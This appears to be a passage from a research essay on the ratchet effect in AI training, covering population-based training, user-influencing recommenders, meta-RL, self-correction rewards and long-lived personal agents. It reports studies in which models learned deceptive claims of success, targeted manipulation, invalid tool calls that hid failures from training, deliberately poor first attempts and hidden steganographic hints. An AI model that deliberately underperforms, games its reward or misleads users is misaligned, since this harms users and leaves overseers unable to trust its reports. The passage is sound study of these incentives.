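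Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, breaks the link between a learner and the state it leaves behind. It runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to a different copy after every step, in a fixed rotation. For example, learner 1 acts in copy 1, collects its reward and moves to copy 2, while learner 10 takes over copy 1 and starts from the state learner 1 left. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

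A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but another learner now receives the benefit of 1. Because the outer loop ranks learners against each other, helping another learner lowers the cooperator's own standing. In both tests, swapping learners between environments reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners, and no swapped Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

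One exception was the setting with ten learners and an interval of one step, where population-based training still led to cooperation up to 20 percent of the time. This is possibly because copies of the same learner often follow each other in the rotation in such a small population, so a cooperator's benefit goes to its own copy.

A job transfer changes a worker's behavior only if the worker can foresee the target, but swapping also works on learners with no foresight, because it changes which of them the outer loop copies.

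### An audience that changes with the recommendations

The dilemma isolates one incentive. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article, to see what selection might do in something closer to a real product. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article type for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users who like what they see at the top become more likely to return, and showing someone a type of article always increases their interest in that type. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict the click.

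An outer loop that ranks recommenders by accuracy doesn't distinguish a recommender that predicts better from one that has ended up with a more predictable audience.

Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 recommenders and an interval of ten steps. Selection made accuracy rise faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

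Much of this drift would have happened anyway, because the simulated users change regardless of the recommender's objective. A more accurate recommender might also shift its audience more by showing people what they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. The selected recommenders caused less drift than the ordinary ones below 60 percent accuracy and more above it. Only this extra drift suggests that selection was rewarding influence over the audience. Weak recommenders may have been too inaccurate for differences in their influence to affect their ranking.

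Even this comparison is confounded, because drift can raise accuracy. A recommender can reach 70 percent by learning or by narrowing its audience to one type, which is easy to predict. A stricter test would rank the recommenders on a recorded audience that none of them had influenced. If the extra drift disappeared, selection must have been rewarding influence over the audience. If it remained, some other effect of the outer loop would have to explain it.

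A self-tightening length budget drifts without such a reward. The model's answers change the record, but the updates don't reinforce changing it.

In this simulation, context swapping had no noticeable effect on drift under population-based training, and without an outer loop it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the task, because each copy of the site develops its own audience, so a good recommendation on one copy may be a bad one on another. Similarly, what a machinist learns in one shop may not work in another with different machines.

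### Users and raters who change

In a later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add the state of mind of the person who supplies the reward to the usual description of a reinforcement-learning problem. This state includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person rates what the system does. The system's actions can change this state, and therefore how the person rates the next action.

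In one example, a system can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first step at −100, but once converted, he rates each further step at +100. A system that adds up the ratings as they come in would lose by influencing Bob over a single step, but gain over any horizon longer than two steps. As in the dilemma, an early loss leads to better conditions later, but here conditions are better because the user has become easier to please.

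A short horizon does not remove every such incentive. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later reduces readers' trust in the site, so a system that counts only the present click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Similarly, under a ratchet, a learner that ignores later periods has no incentive to hold back, but also none to avoid wearing out whatever it depends on.

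They also describe an outer loop that is easy to miss. Many recommenders choose the item that scores highest on a predicted long-term measure, such as how long the user will stay in the session. Each choice looks short-sighted because the system only picks the top-scoring item, but the predictor is trained on earlier sessions, which include what the user and the system did after each recommendation. The operator deploys the system, collects new sessions and retrains the predictor. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same policy as full reinforcement learning on the long-term measure.

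As a check, suppose a system in the dilemma predicts total reward over this step and the next, and always takes the action with the higher prediction. Defecting adds 1/2 now and subtracts 1 afterwards, so data that include both actions will favor cooperating by 1/2. The system would start to cooperate after its first retraining, yet an engineer could truthfully report that it only ever picks the immediate option with the highest prediction. Carroll and colleagues caution that real predictions are noisy, that users change for other reasons, and that operators filter and reorder the recommendations, all of which may weaken the effect.

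Language models now learn from users too. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded and to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement. When only 2 percent of users would reward such harmful advice, it learned to recognize them from cues in their background and treated everyone else normally.

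One of their settings comes close to changing the rater. The user asks whether to try something harmful, decides whether to follow the model's advice, and then rates the rest of the conversation. The simulation was designed so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, and the model learned to leave out the risks. But no conversation in the study lasted more than two turns, and all of this influence raised ratings within a single episode, where ordinary training gives credit for it. The experiment had no users who returned with higher expectations or left for good, so it can't show whether training would reward a model for shaping its future audience.

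Live products have returning users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which users talked to one of three versions of a chat model. The versions were trained with different weights on a prediction of whether the user would leave a "Love" reaction, and each answered at least a million prompts. Versions trained with more weight got more reactions, but the one with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily. A warm goodbye may attract reactions. Ending the conversation also removes later messages that might have earned none, which would raise the share of messages with a reaction. Only the second explanation involves the model changing its own inputs, and the reaction rate alone can't distinguish between the two.

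Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a clearer case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. By March 2026, the coding company Cursor was using a system that trains a coding model on its users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. At first the system discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad results.

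The same model also learned behavior that resembled the machine-shop quota. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and the rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Unlike the quota, this behavior didn't depend on later targets, because asking a question brought a better immediate reward than a risky edit.

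### Standards that rise with quality

Raters could also create a ratchet. Suppose people judge an answer by how far it exceeds their expectations, and those expectations move towards the quality they get. This is the target rule with a person's standards in place of *B*. After a run of excellent answers, a merely good one would get a thumbs-down. None of the studies above measured whether raters' standards rise in this way, so this argument is based only on the model.

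A plain policy gradient would not learn to perform worse to keep raters' standards from rising, because it treats those standards like any other target set by earlier episodes. Rising standards matter even less when raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, because both answers are judged by the same standard.

An outer loop could instead favor a model that delivers its best quality only at the end. Suppose a company gives two versions of a model to separate groups of users for ten weeks and keeps the version with the better ratings in the final week. Both groups' expectations start at 6. One version delivers quality of 10 throughout, while the other delivers 6 until the last week and then 10. By then the first group's expectations have climbed close to 10, so the first version scores about zero. The second beats its users' expectations by 4, so the company keeps it. Scoring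 the whole test would reverse the result. With a λ of 0.5, the steady version beats expectations by a total of almost 8 and the late improver by 4.

The final-week rule is therefore the dangerous part. Carlsmith gives a similar example: designers have 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. In the user test, a version with fixed weights would need some way to tell that the final week had come, so that test is less worrying for an ordinary trial than for a system that keeps training during use.

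### Choosing among checkpoints, runs and methods

Language model developers routinely act as an outer loop by selecting among models, though few describe it that way. They most often choose among checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. Williams and colleagues evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward and said that developers would choose the same one in practice.

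Picking the checkpoint with the highest reward would be a poor rule under a ratcheted target. The worker who makes ten units earns a net reward of 1 in the first episode and −3 in the long run, even though his behavior doesn't change. The rule would favor an early checkpoint, from before the target had caught up with output. It would therefore select for an easy target instead of restraint, and the chosen policy may be undertrained.

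Hyperparameter search, in which developers train several runs with different settings and keep the best, more closely resembles Krueger and colleagues' experiment. Each run can build up its own record, which then affects its later episodes. In two runs of the worker's problem, for example, a low learning rate might leave one policy working hard only 20 percent of the time, while the other works hard 90 percent of the time.

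| Run | Average output | Long-run reward against its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard 20% of the time | 6.8 | −0.6 |
| Works hard 90% of the time | 9.6 | −2.7 |

A search that ranked runs by final reward would keep the first run. It would favor holding back, even though no update in either run did, because it compares policies after each has settled into the target it created. The same could happen with a length budget based on the shortest correct answer so far. A run that never found a very short correct answer would keep a loose budget and continue to earn full credit for long answers.

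The remedy is to judge every run by the same outside standard. Against a fixed target, the second run wins if its extra output is worth more than the effort. Models trained with the length-budget methods were compared in a roughly similar way, on fixed tests of accuracy and answer length. Context swapping achieves a related separation during training, but a common test is much simpler at the end of a run.

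Cursor's procedure falls somewhere in between. Before each release, the company runs the new version through standard tests to catch serious loss of ability, and it also compares versions on live users. In one comparison, 2.28 percent more of the model's edits survived in users' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Earlier versions' effects on users' habits can influence the live measures but not the fixed tests. However, successive versions inherit much the same users and code, so a version that kept expectations low would mostly benefit its successor. Unless the company gave each version its own users for a long time, selection would have little chance to favor that behavior.

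Researchers also select among training methods, and the standard they use to compare them can undo a safeguard. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to set itself a low target by writing correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Their method gives each step credit only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. The model trained this way did not learn to write trivial tests.

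The model trained with this method earned less measured reward, but its code did better on unseen high-quality tests. A laboratory that chose its training method by measured reward would therefore have picked ordinary reinforcement learning and the easy tests that came with it. Short-sighted updates give no protection if the people choosing the algorithm favor the results of long-sighted updates.

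Farquhar and colleagues also found that the safeguard depends on where the overseer's forecast comes from. In a loan-approval task, the model had to summarize an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then use the summary to decide on the loan. When they replaced the forecast with the actual result after a frozen copy of a model finished the task, the trained model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. Each update still covered a single step, but the reward again depended on the later outcome, much as it does when a recommender ranks items by predicted session length.

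Carlsmith mentions researchers' choice of algorithms as a possible outer loop, but thinks it is generally too weak compared with gradient descent to have much effect on whether a model comes to care about the distant future. A rough estimate of the information involved supports him for one-off choices. Picking the best of eight checkpoints conveys at most three bits, and picking the best of 1,000 learners about ten. That can be enough to choose between two habits that training has already produced, such as working fast and working slowly, but it is far too little to build a complicated strategy from scratch. Population-based training repeats the selection after every interval and copies the winners' weights, so the effect of selection can accumulate over a run.

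## Agents trained on several episodes at once

A return that covers several episodes can give a learner far more information about later reward than an outer loop does. Meta-reinforcement learning uses such a return. It trains an agent on many related tasks, allows several episodes at each one, and scores the whole sequence of episodes, so the agent learns how to improve at an unfamiliar task.

RL², a method from 2016, set the pattern for later ones. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) describes it as a recurrent network that carries memory from one episode to the next and is trained with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximize total reward over all the episodes. When the trained agent meets a new maze, its weights stay fixed and it learns by updating its memory. It might search for the exit in the first episode and walk straight there in the second.

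Each episode still ends in a reset, but the incentivized episode is now the whole sequence. If the agent does badly in the first episode and better in the third as a result, the updates reinforce the bad start. Training a drill operator on several nights at a time could therefore reinforce a bad night for its effect on later nights, which single-night training did not do.

### How LaMer credits one attempt for the next

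Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, brought this idea to agents built on language models. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at the same task, each from the same starting state. The return for an action at step *t* of attempt *n* is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

Here *g* is the ordinary return within one attempt, and *N* is the number of attempts, which are numbered from zero. The sum adds the full return of every later attempt, multiplied by γ<sub>traj</sub> once for each attempt after the current one, up to and including that later attempt. This factor has the same role as β. Its default value is 0.6, so reward in the next attempt counts for 60 percent and reward in the one after for 36 percent.

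After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. Both the reflection and the record of the failed attempt stay in its context. Training treats the reflection as an action and scores it by the reward of the next attempt, so a useful reflection earns credit even though it doesn't solve the task itself.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with a model trained on single attempts using GiGPO, a policy-gradient method for agents. Both started from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used the same update algorithm and number of attempts per update. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts at Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online store).

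| Task | Training | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Single attempts | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Single attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Single attempts | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

The agent trained on single attempts barely improved when it was allowed to retry. Giving it access to its earlier attempts and reflections helped somewhat on MineSweeper, where it reached 60.4 percent, but not on Webshop. LaMer gained much more from its second and third attempts.

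On two of the three tasks, LaMer also did worse on its first try, by about eight points on MineSweeper and six on Webshop. It still scores higher by its own return, which gives less weight to later successes. With γ<sub>traj</sub> = 0.6, a success counts as 1 on the first try, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third, and LaMer scores 0.60 on MineSweeper while the other agent scores 0.54. LaMer scores higher there for any γ<sub>traj</sub> above about 0.36.

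That doesn't prove that the agent gave up early success to get it. The single-attempt method trained on 24 first attempts at each task, while LaMer trained on eight first attempts and up to 16 later ones, so LaMer had less practice at first attempts. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer was better from the first attempt, at 47.7 percent against 39.1 on MineSweeper and 17.6 against 5.9 on Sokoban.

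They also trained models with different values of γ<sub>traj</sub>. By the third attempt, 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 worked best on MineSweeper, where what the agent uncovers early is more useful later. Comparing models like these could also settle whether the agent gives up success on the first attempt to do better on later ones. It does if first-attempt success falls steadily as γ<sub>traj</sub> rises and everything else stays the same.

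### The worker with three episodes

None of these tasks gets harder after a good attempt, so none of them has a ratchet. Suppose LaMer's return is applied instead to the worker who can make ten units or six, with three episodes, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6. An extra unit made in the third episode keeps its full value. An extra unit made in the second raises the third target by half a unit, which subtracts 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from its value. An extra unit made in the first raises the second target by half a unit and the third by a quarter, which subtracts 0.30 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.39.

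| Episode | Value of an extra unit | Value of four extra units | Cost of effort | Gain from working hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 2.44 | 3 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 2.80 | 3 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 1.00 |

The agent should therefore hold back in the first two episodes and work hard in the last. From a starting target of 6, this plan earns 0, 0 and 1, for a discounted total of 0.36. Working hard throughout earns 1, −1 and −2, for a discounted total of −0.32.

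The best plan depends on β. Below about 0.41, the agent should work hard in all three episodes. Between 0.41 and 0.5, it should hold back only in the first, because an extra unit there raises two later targets. Above 0.5, it should hold back in both of the first two.

The agent also needs information about which episode it is in. Without it, the agent would have to choose one level of effort for all three. LaMer's update adds up the gains in the last column without discounting the later episodes again. The total is 0.24, so the update would train such an agent to work hard in every episode, although it would earn more by never working hard. Here a return that spans episodes restores the ratchet effect only for an agent that can keep track of them.

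This argument is a derivation, not an experimental result. LaMer also removes the motive to hold back by ending the trial as soon as an attempt succeeds. If the worker's trial ended the first time he made ten units, he would have no later target to protect. Working hard in the first episode would earn him 1, and waiting would reduce that to 0.6 or 0.36. In LaMer's tasks, a success gives 10 points once, so failing on purpose can only delay or lose the reward. An agent might still make a less promising first attempt to learn something, but it has no reason to hide what it can do.

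### Why agents fail to learn an early sacrifice

Training may not produce an agent that gives up early reward, even when doing so would increase its total reward. Norman and Clune showed this with methods that, like RL², maximize total reward over a sequence of episodes. In their simplest test, the agent had 100 pulls on a set of slot machines. The first machine always gave a reward of 0.5. The others gave unknown amounts that averaged zero across the set, but the best of them gave more than 0.5. A good player gives up some reward early to sample the others, then keeps returning to the best one.

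RL² earned 56.1 on average. In four of five training runs, it learned to pull only the guaranteed machine, which gave a total of exactly 50. Norman and Clune's method earned 127.7, and Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for such problems, earned 123.3.

They trace the failure to two conditions. The best plan has to give up reward early, and the sacrifice has to pay only if good play reliably follows it. Training then goes wrong in four steps:

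1. The untrained agent can't yet make use of what it discovers. It may find the best machine and then fail to go back to it.
2. Exploring therefore lowers its total reward.
3. The updates teach it to avoid exploring.
4. Without exploring, it never has discoveries to practise on, so it never learns to use them.

A second test shows how reliable the agent may need to be. The agent has several episodes on the same grid and can't see the rewards, which are drawn uniformly from between −4 and 2. It loses 1 point on average each time it steps on a new reward. One in three rewards is positive, and these average 1 point, so each discovery adds about a third of a point to every later episode in which the agent returns to the good ones. The agent needs three later episodes to make up the loss if it always finds its way back, and six if it does so only half the time. RL² and a later method, VariBAD,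 hardly moved and earned 0.2, against 2.0 for Norman and Clune's method. In a third test, a maze with the same kind of trade-off, RL² and VariBAD both learned to spin on the spot.

In variants of the first two tests, agents could explore without first sacrificing reward. When the guaranteed machine gave zero reward, RL² sampled the others and did well, even though this version offered strictly less reward. When the hidden rewards ranged from 0 to 2, the other methods explored the grid and earned reasonable totals. The methods had therefore failed to explore in the original tests more because they had to sacrifice reward first than because the tasks were difficult.

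Norman and Clune address this by training two policies. One tries to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode, while the other explores and is scored only by how well the first one does afterwards. After training, they test how many exploring episodes to run before switching to the first policy. Low reward doesn't reduce the exploring policy's own score, so early losses can't train it to stop exploring. Norman and Clune warn that this could be dangerous for a physical robot, because penalties for harmful actions would have little effect on a policy that isn't scored on its own reward.

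The same design would also lead an agent to game the worker's ratchet. A policy scored only by the next episode's earnings would choose low effort, since that leaves the target at 6 instead of 8. Testing every possible switch from low to high effort over three episodes would then give totals of −2, 0, 1 and 0 for zero, one, two and three episodes of low effort. The test would therefore select two episodes of low effort followed by one of high effort.

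### Whether holding back meets the same obstacle

Holding back satisfies the first of Norman and Clune's conditions, because the worker gives up a bonus today. In the running example it does not satisfy the second, because the worker needs no later skill to collect the benefit. A target two units lower adds two to the next bonus whether or not the worker then works hard.

The first updates to an agent that starts out choosing at random would therefore push it, on average, in the right direction, towards low effort in the first two episodes and high effort in the third. Each push has the size shown in the table, whatever the agent does in the other episodes, as long as its effort doesn't depend on the target. If anything, this sacrifice should be easier to learn than exploration.

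With many real targets, holding back is less reliably rewarded. HAPO, from Huang and colleagues, bases its length reward on a model's shortest correct answer so far, and keeping that record longer helps only if the next answer is correct. Take the earlier example of a model that could cut its answer from 500 tokens to 167 at once or stop at 289 on the way. If a single return covered both answers, stopping at 289 would lower the model's reward by 0.25 now and let it earn an extra 0.62 next time. At a β of 0.6, this raises the expected return only if the second answer is correct at least 68 percent of the time. A weak model would learn to cut to 167 at once, and might start to shorten its answers in stages only after it had become reliable.

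An agent also has less reason to hold back if it is unsure of the rule. Suppose that some tasks have a ratcheted target and others a fixed one, and that the agent can't tell which it faces. If it works hard in the first episode, it finds out, because the next target will be 8 if the target is ratcheted and 6 if it is fixed. If it makes six units, the next target is 6 in both cases. With three episodes and a β of 0.6, the agent should hold back at first only if the chance of a ratchet is above 69 percent. The threshold would be 64 percent if it learned nothing from working hard. Roy wasn't unsure of the rule, because Starkey had told him what it was.

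The obstacle that Norman and Clune found therefore gives only partial protection. It is weakest where reward rises with each unit above a target and the agent knows how the target moves. Norman and Clune also mention AdA, a large meta-learning agent from 2023 whose developers observed that it always maximized reward in the current episode. Its tasks may never have required it to sacrifice reward in the current episode, or its training may have been unable to find such a sacrifice.

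### Lower first attempts in newer work

Later methods drop LaMer's rule that a success ends the trial. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count successes over three episodes without discounting, so an agent can succeed up to three times. They trained models on five games, including Wordle and a simplified blackjack, and tested them on two unseen games.

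In the third episode, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on several episodes at once solved 55 percent of mazes, compared with 45 percent for a model trained on single episodes. On Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the figures were 59 and 21 percent. The model trained on several episodes also explored more after failing, visiting an average of 4.69 new squares on its second attempt at a maze, compared with 1.64 for the untrained model. Single-episode training produced most of that increase, raising the average to 4.11.

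With a 14-billion-parameter model, success in the first episode could fall. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the first episode to gather information. The fall could also come from how they chose checkpoints. For this comparison they used the checkpoint with the best third-episode success rate, which could do poorly in the first episode even if no update ever rewarded that. Reporting success in all three episodes for every model's final checkpoint would help to separate these explanations.

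If all three episodes counted equally for the worker, an extra unit would be worth 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 of its face value, so the plan would stay the same and the motive to hold back would be stronger. Lin and colleagues' games provide no such motive, because the task doesn't change after a success. An agent that fails deliberately in them gives up a full success and could gain only information.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train an agent that searches for an answer, reflects and searches again. They too leave later episodes undiscounted, and they add an option to give some early episodes no reward of their own. The agent can then explore in those episodes without losing reward, which they found helpful on questions that need many searches. Under a ratchet, the same option would also let the agent hold back without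 losing reward. A worker who could earn no bonus in the first two periods would gain nothing from working hard in them, and hard work would still raise the later targets.

### Paying for improvement over the last attempt

The reward can also create a ratchet. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards each episode with its result minus the previous episode's result. Each result becomes the next episode's target in full, which is a λ of 1. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the final result. With the paper's discount factor of 0.6, a point earned in either of the first two episodes keeps 40 percent of its value, because it lowers the next episode's reward by a point, which is discounted to 0.6.

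Yang and colleagues say their agent has no incentive to maximize reward in the first two of its three episodes. That is true of the undiscounted sum, but the discounted return still gives early success some weight. The reward is 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, so winning the first episode is worth 8 points more than losing it, other things equal. The agent has no reason to lose on purpose, though experimenting puts less of its return at risk.

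The worker's case differs because the ratchet follows only his output, not his effort. If the target followed his bonus minus his effort, as it effectively does under MAGE, working hard would still leave him better off in every episode.

On Sokoban, MAGE's success rate rose from 40.6 percent to 77.3 percent, which Yang and colleagues describe as a slow start and a high finish. The figures count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they can't fall, and an agent that simply retried would also show some rise. Yang and colleagues didn't design their experiments to detect deliberate underperformance. The opponents in their two games, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker, play fixed strategies, whereas an opponent that played better after losing would give the agent a reason to hide its strength.

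The clearest case of a model spoiling its early work comes from self-correction training, where a model answers, looks at its answer and tries again. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added a bonus to the second attempt, equal to a multiple of its improvement over the first, to stop the model from repeating itself. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warned that a model rewarded only for this improvement might worsen its first answer on purpose.

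Whether an agent learns to spoil its first attempt depends on whether training credits that attempt with rewards earned on the second. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus is ten times the improvement. If training adds up the rewards from both attempts, being right twice earns 2, while being wrong and then right earns 11. If it scores each attempt separately, the first attempt earns 1 for being right and nothing for being wrong, and the second is scored with the first result treated as fixed. The 2025 paper describes the earlier method as scoring each attempt separately, which removes the reason to spoil the first one.

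*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a picture of a chart, then revise the code after seeing what it draws. A single return covered both attempts, so credit crossed from one to the next. In three of the runs, the return was the second attempt's score, with or without two additions: 0.1 for beating the first attempt, and half of the first attempt's score.

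| Reward | First attempts that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second score only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| Plus 0.1 for improving | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| Plus 0.1 for improving and half the first score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With the bonus alone, the model learned to write extremely poor first attempts, which Tang and colleagues call intentional. More than a third of them didn't run. The first attempt's score had become the target for the second to beat, so the model kept it low. The second score still rose slightly, and anyone who looked only at the finished charts would have missed the problem.

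This trained language model's behavior follows the logic of the ratchet effect, although both attempts belong to one conversation and the designers treated them as a single episode. The first attempt earned no reward of its own, so the model lost none by lowering its quality, just as a manager loses nothing by spending money that would otherwise go back to headquarters.

The gross failures stopped once half the first score counted, but a small incentive to do worse on the first attempt remained. Scores run from 0 to 1 in training, so lowering the first score by 0.02 would lose 0.01 and could still gain the full 0.1. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, that incentive was present, but the model did not pursue it. Instead, it repeated its first answer in 55.6 percent of cases.

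Norman and Clune's second condition may explain why. Tang and colleagues found that, before this training, their model tended to make working charts worse when revising them. A slightly flawed first attempt is worthwhile only if a better one reliably follows, but almost any revision improves on code that doesn't run. As models get better at revising their own work, the subtler form of holding back should become easier to learn.

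Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, met the same problem when training a model to defend its answers. The model answers a question, argues against its answer, and then gives a final answer. The reward is highest for a right final answer when both the first answer and the objection were wrong, which could lead a model to start with a mistake on purpose. Abbasloo and Cheng report that this exploit occurred in their code but give no figures for it.

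In the published runs, a model can't gain reward by making a deliberate mistake. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer earns 1, and judging the objection correctly earns 0.4, for a total of 2.4. After two wrong answers, a right final answer counts double, so the total is again 2.4. The trained models got the final answer right after two wrong ones only about 4 percent of the time, so a deliberate mistake would nearly always lose reward. Accuracy on first answers rose during training, from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for one model and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for the other.

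## Agents that remember their record and can read how their budgets are set

The chart-drawing model learned to spoil its first attempts because training scored both attempts together. Personal agents, which reached the general public in late 2026, may work for the same person for months and keep notes. Even if training never scored anything longer than a single task, such an agent might hold back after working out how good performance would affect its later budgets, as Starkey worked out what a good night would do to the price of the job.

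### What personal agents keep between tasks

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, which stores the user's data and the credentials for every service the user connects. Muse remembers details the user mentioned only once, keeps working after the user closes the app, and shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do.

OpenAI sells similar agents called dots, which its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents as assistants with ongoing responsibilities, such as watching for apartments or finding customers for a growing business. A dot can save private notes while it does research nobody asked for. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* adds that a dot keeps what it learned from an app even after the user disconnects the app. Users can't remove single memories and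 have to delete the whole dot to clear what it has retained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

These agents therefore have plenty of carry-over state, but a ratchet also requires a rule that ties later resources to present performance. Muse's users choose which apps it can reach and how much access it gets, and they can pay for a plan that does more. OpenAI told Engadget that a dot chooses its models the same way on the Plus and Pro plans, though the daily caps on its larger jobs differ. A cap that depends only on the plan gives an agent no reason to use up today's allowance to influence tomorrow's. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) examines Muse, OpenClaw and Manus and concludes that users configure the permissions and buy the tier, while the agent earns and loses nothing.

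Users could still create a ratchet informally. Someone who gets a report in an hour may expect the next one in an hour, as the employer did when the accounting team closed the books too quickly. But a user who is happy with how Muse sorts the mail may also let it send replies, in which case good work leads to the agent being allowed to do more.

### Su's contract for a long-lived agent

Su, who works at the carmaker Geely and City University of Hong Kong, proposes to make the link between record and resources explicit. Under this system, called PAIR, software outside the model decides how strong a model the agent may use for each task, how long it may think, how much memory it gets and what it may do. Authority runs from level 0, where the agent can only read files and mail, to level 4, where it can spend money with the user's approval for each payment. At regular intervals, a review updates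 the agent's reputation:

$$\text{rep}_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,\text{rep}_t + \eta\,\hat s_t$$

Here *ŝ* is a score between 0 and 1 that combines verified success, speed, cost and audit results, and η sets how much the latest score counts. The new reputation helps determine promotions, demotions and the next budget.

This is the same equation as the worker's ratcheted target, with η in place of λ, but the consequence has the opposite sign. A high target takes something away from the worker later, whereas a high reputation brings the agent more resources. Suppose each point of reputation added a point to pay in every period. An extra unit of output would then be worth

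$$1 + \frac{\beta\eta}{1-\beta(1-\eta)}$$

With η at 0.5 and β at 0.9, that value is 1.82, compared with 0.18 under the ratchet. An agent that takes future reward into account would work harder under Su's rule than its immediate reward justifies.

The part of the score that measures spending could still create a ratchet. If the review compared an agent's spending with its own recent average, spending less one week would make the next week's standard harder to meet. Su's audits wouldn't catch an agent that responded by holding back, because they check for false claims of success. A worker who holds back and makes six units can truthfully report six. Roy could measure how much he held back only because he knew how much he could have produced.

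Su also argues that persistence is what makes lasting effort possible, and gives the minimum weight on the future at which an agent will keep working hard:

$$\beta^* = \frac{u_L - u_H}{u_L}$$

In this formula, *u<sub>H</sub>* and *u<sub>L</sub>* are the agent's expected pay per task, minus the cost of effort, when it works hard and when it doesn't. If *u<sub>L</sub>* is 0.5 and *u<sub>H</sub>* is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2. The agent accepts the smaller amount because a verified failure permanently ends its bonuses.

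The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that low effort always ends the bonuses and high effort always preserves them. Su's principal sees outcomes rather than effort, so an agent can fail despite high effort or succeed despite low effort. Suppose high effort succeeds 90 percent of the time and low effort 60 percent, and the principal checks half of all results. Low effort then raises the chance of losing the bonuses from 5 to 20 percent. With the same pay, the agent needs a β of about 0.65.

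Su holds that β is a property of the software around a model, not of the model's weights, and that letting an agent keep its memory and tenure raises β. That is true of what the agent stands to gain or lose, but Su's simulation doesn't show whether a given model takes those gains and losses into account. The simulated agent is a formula that picks the best effort level, and Su set the weight it puts on the future by hand, at 0, 0.2 or 0.5.

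Even with that weight built in, tenure made almost no difference. Over 20 runs of 3,000 tasks, the full system delivered 16.67 units of value per unit of resources, compared with 7.09 for an agent with a fixed prompt and fixed resources. Setting the weight on the future to zero lowered the full system's figure only to 16.66, while removing the part that matches resources to tasks lowered it to 3.56. Su explains that the immediate bonus already justified effort in this set-up, so concern for the future added nothing, though it might matter where checks are weaker or bonuses smaller. The simulation also gave agents in the full system a built-in reward for effort that the others lacked. That reward alone would lead an agent to choose an effort of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than half of the 0.556 average in the full system.

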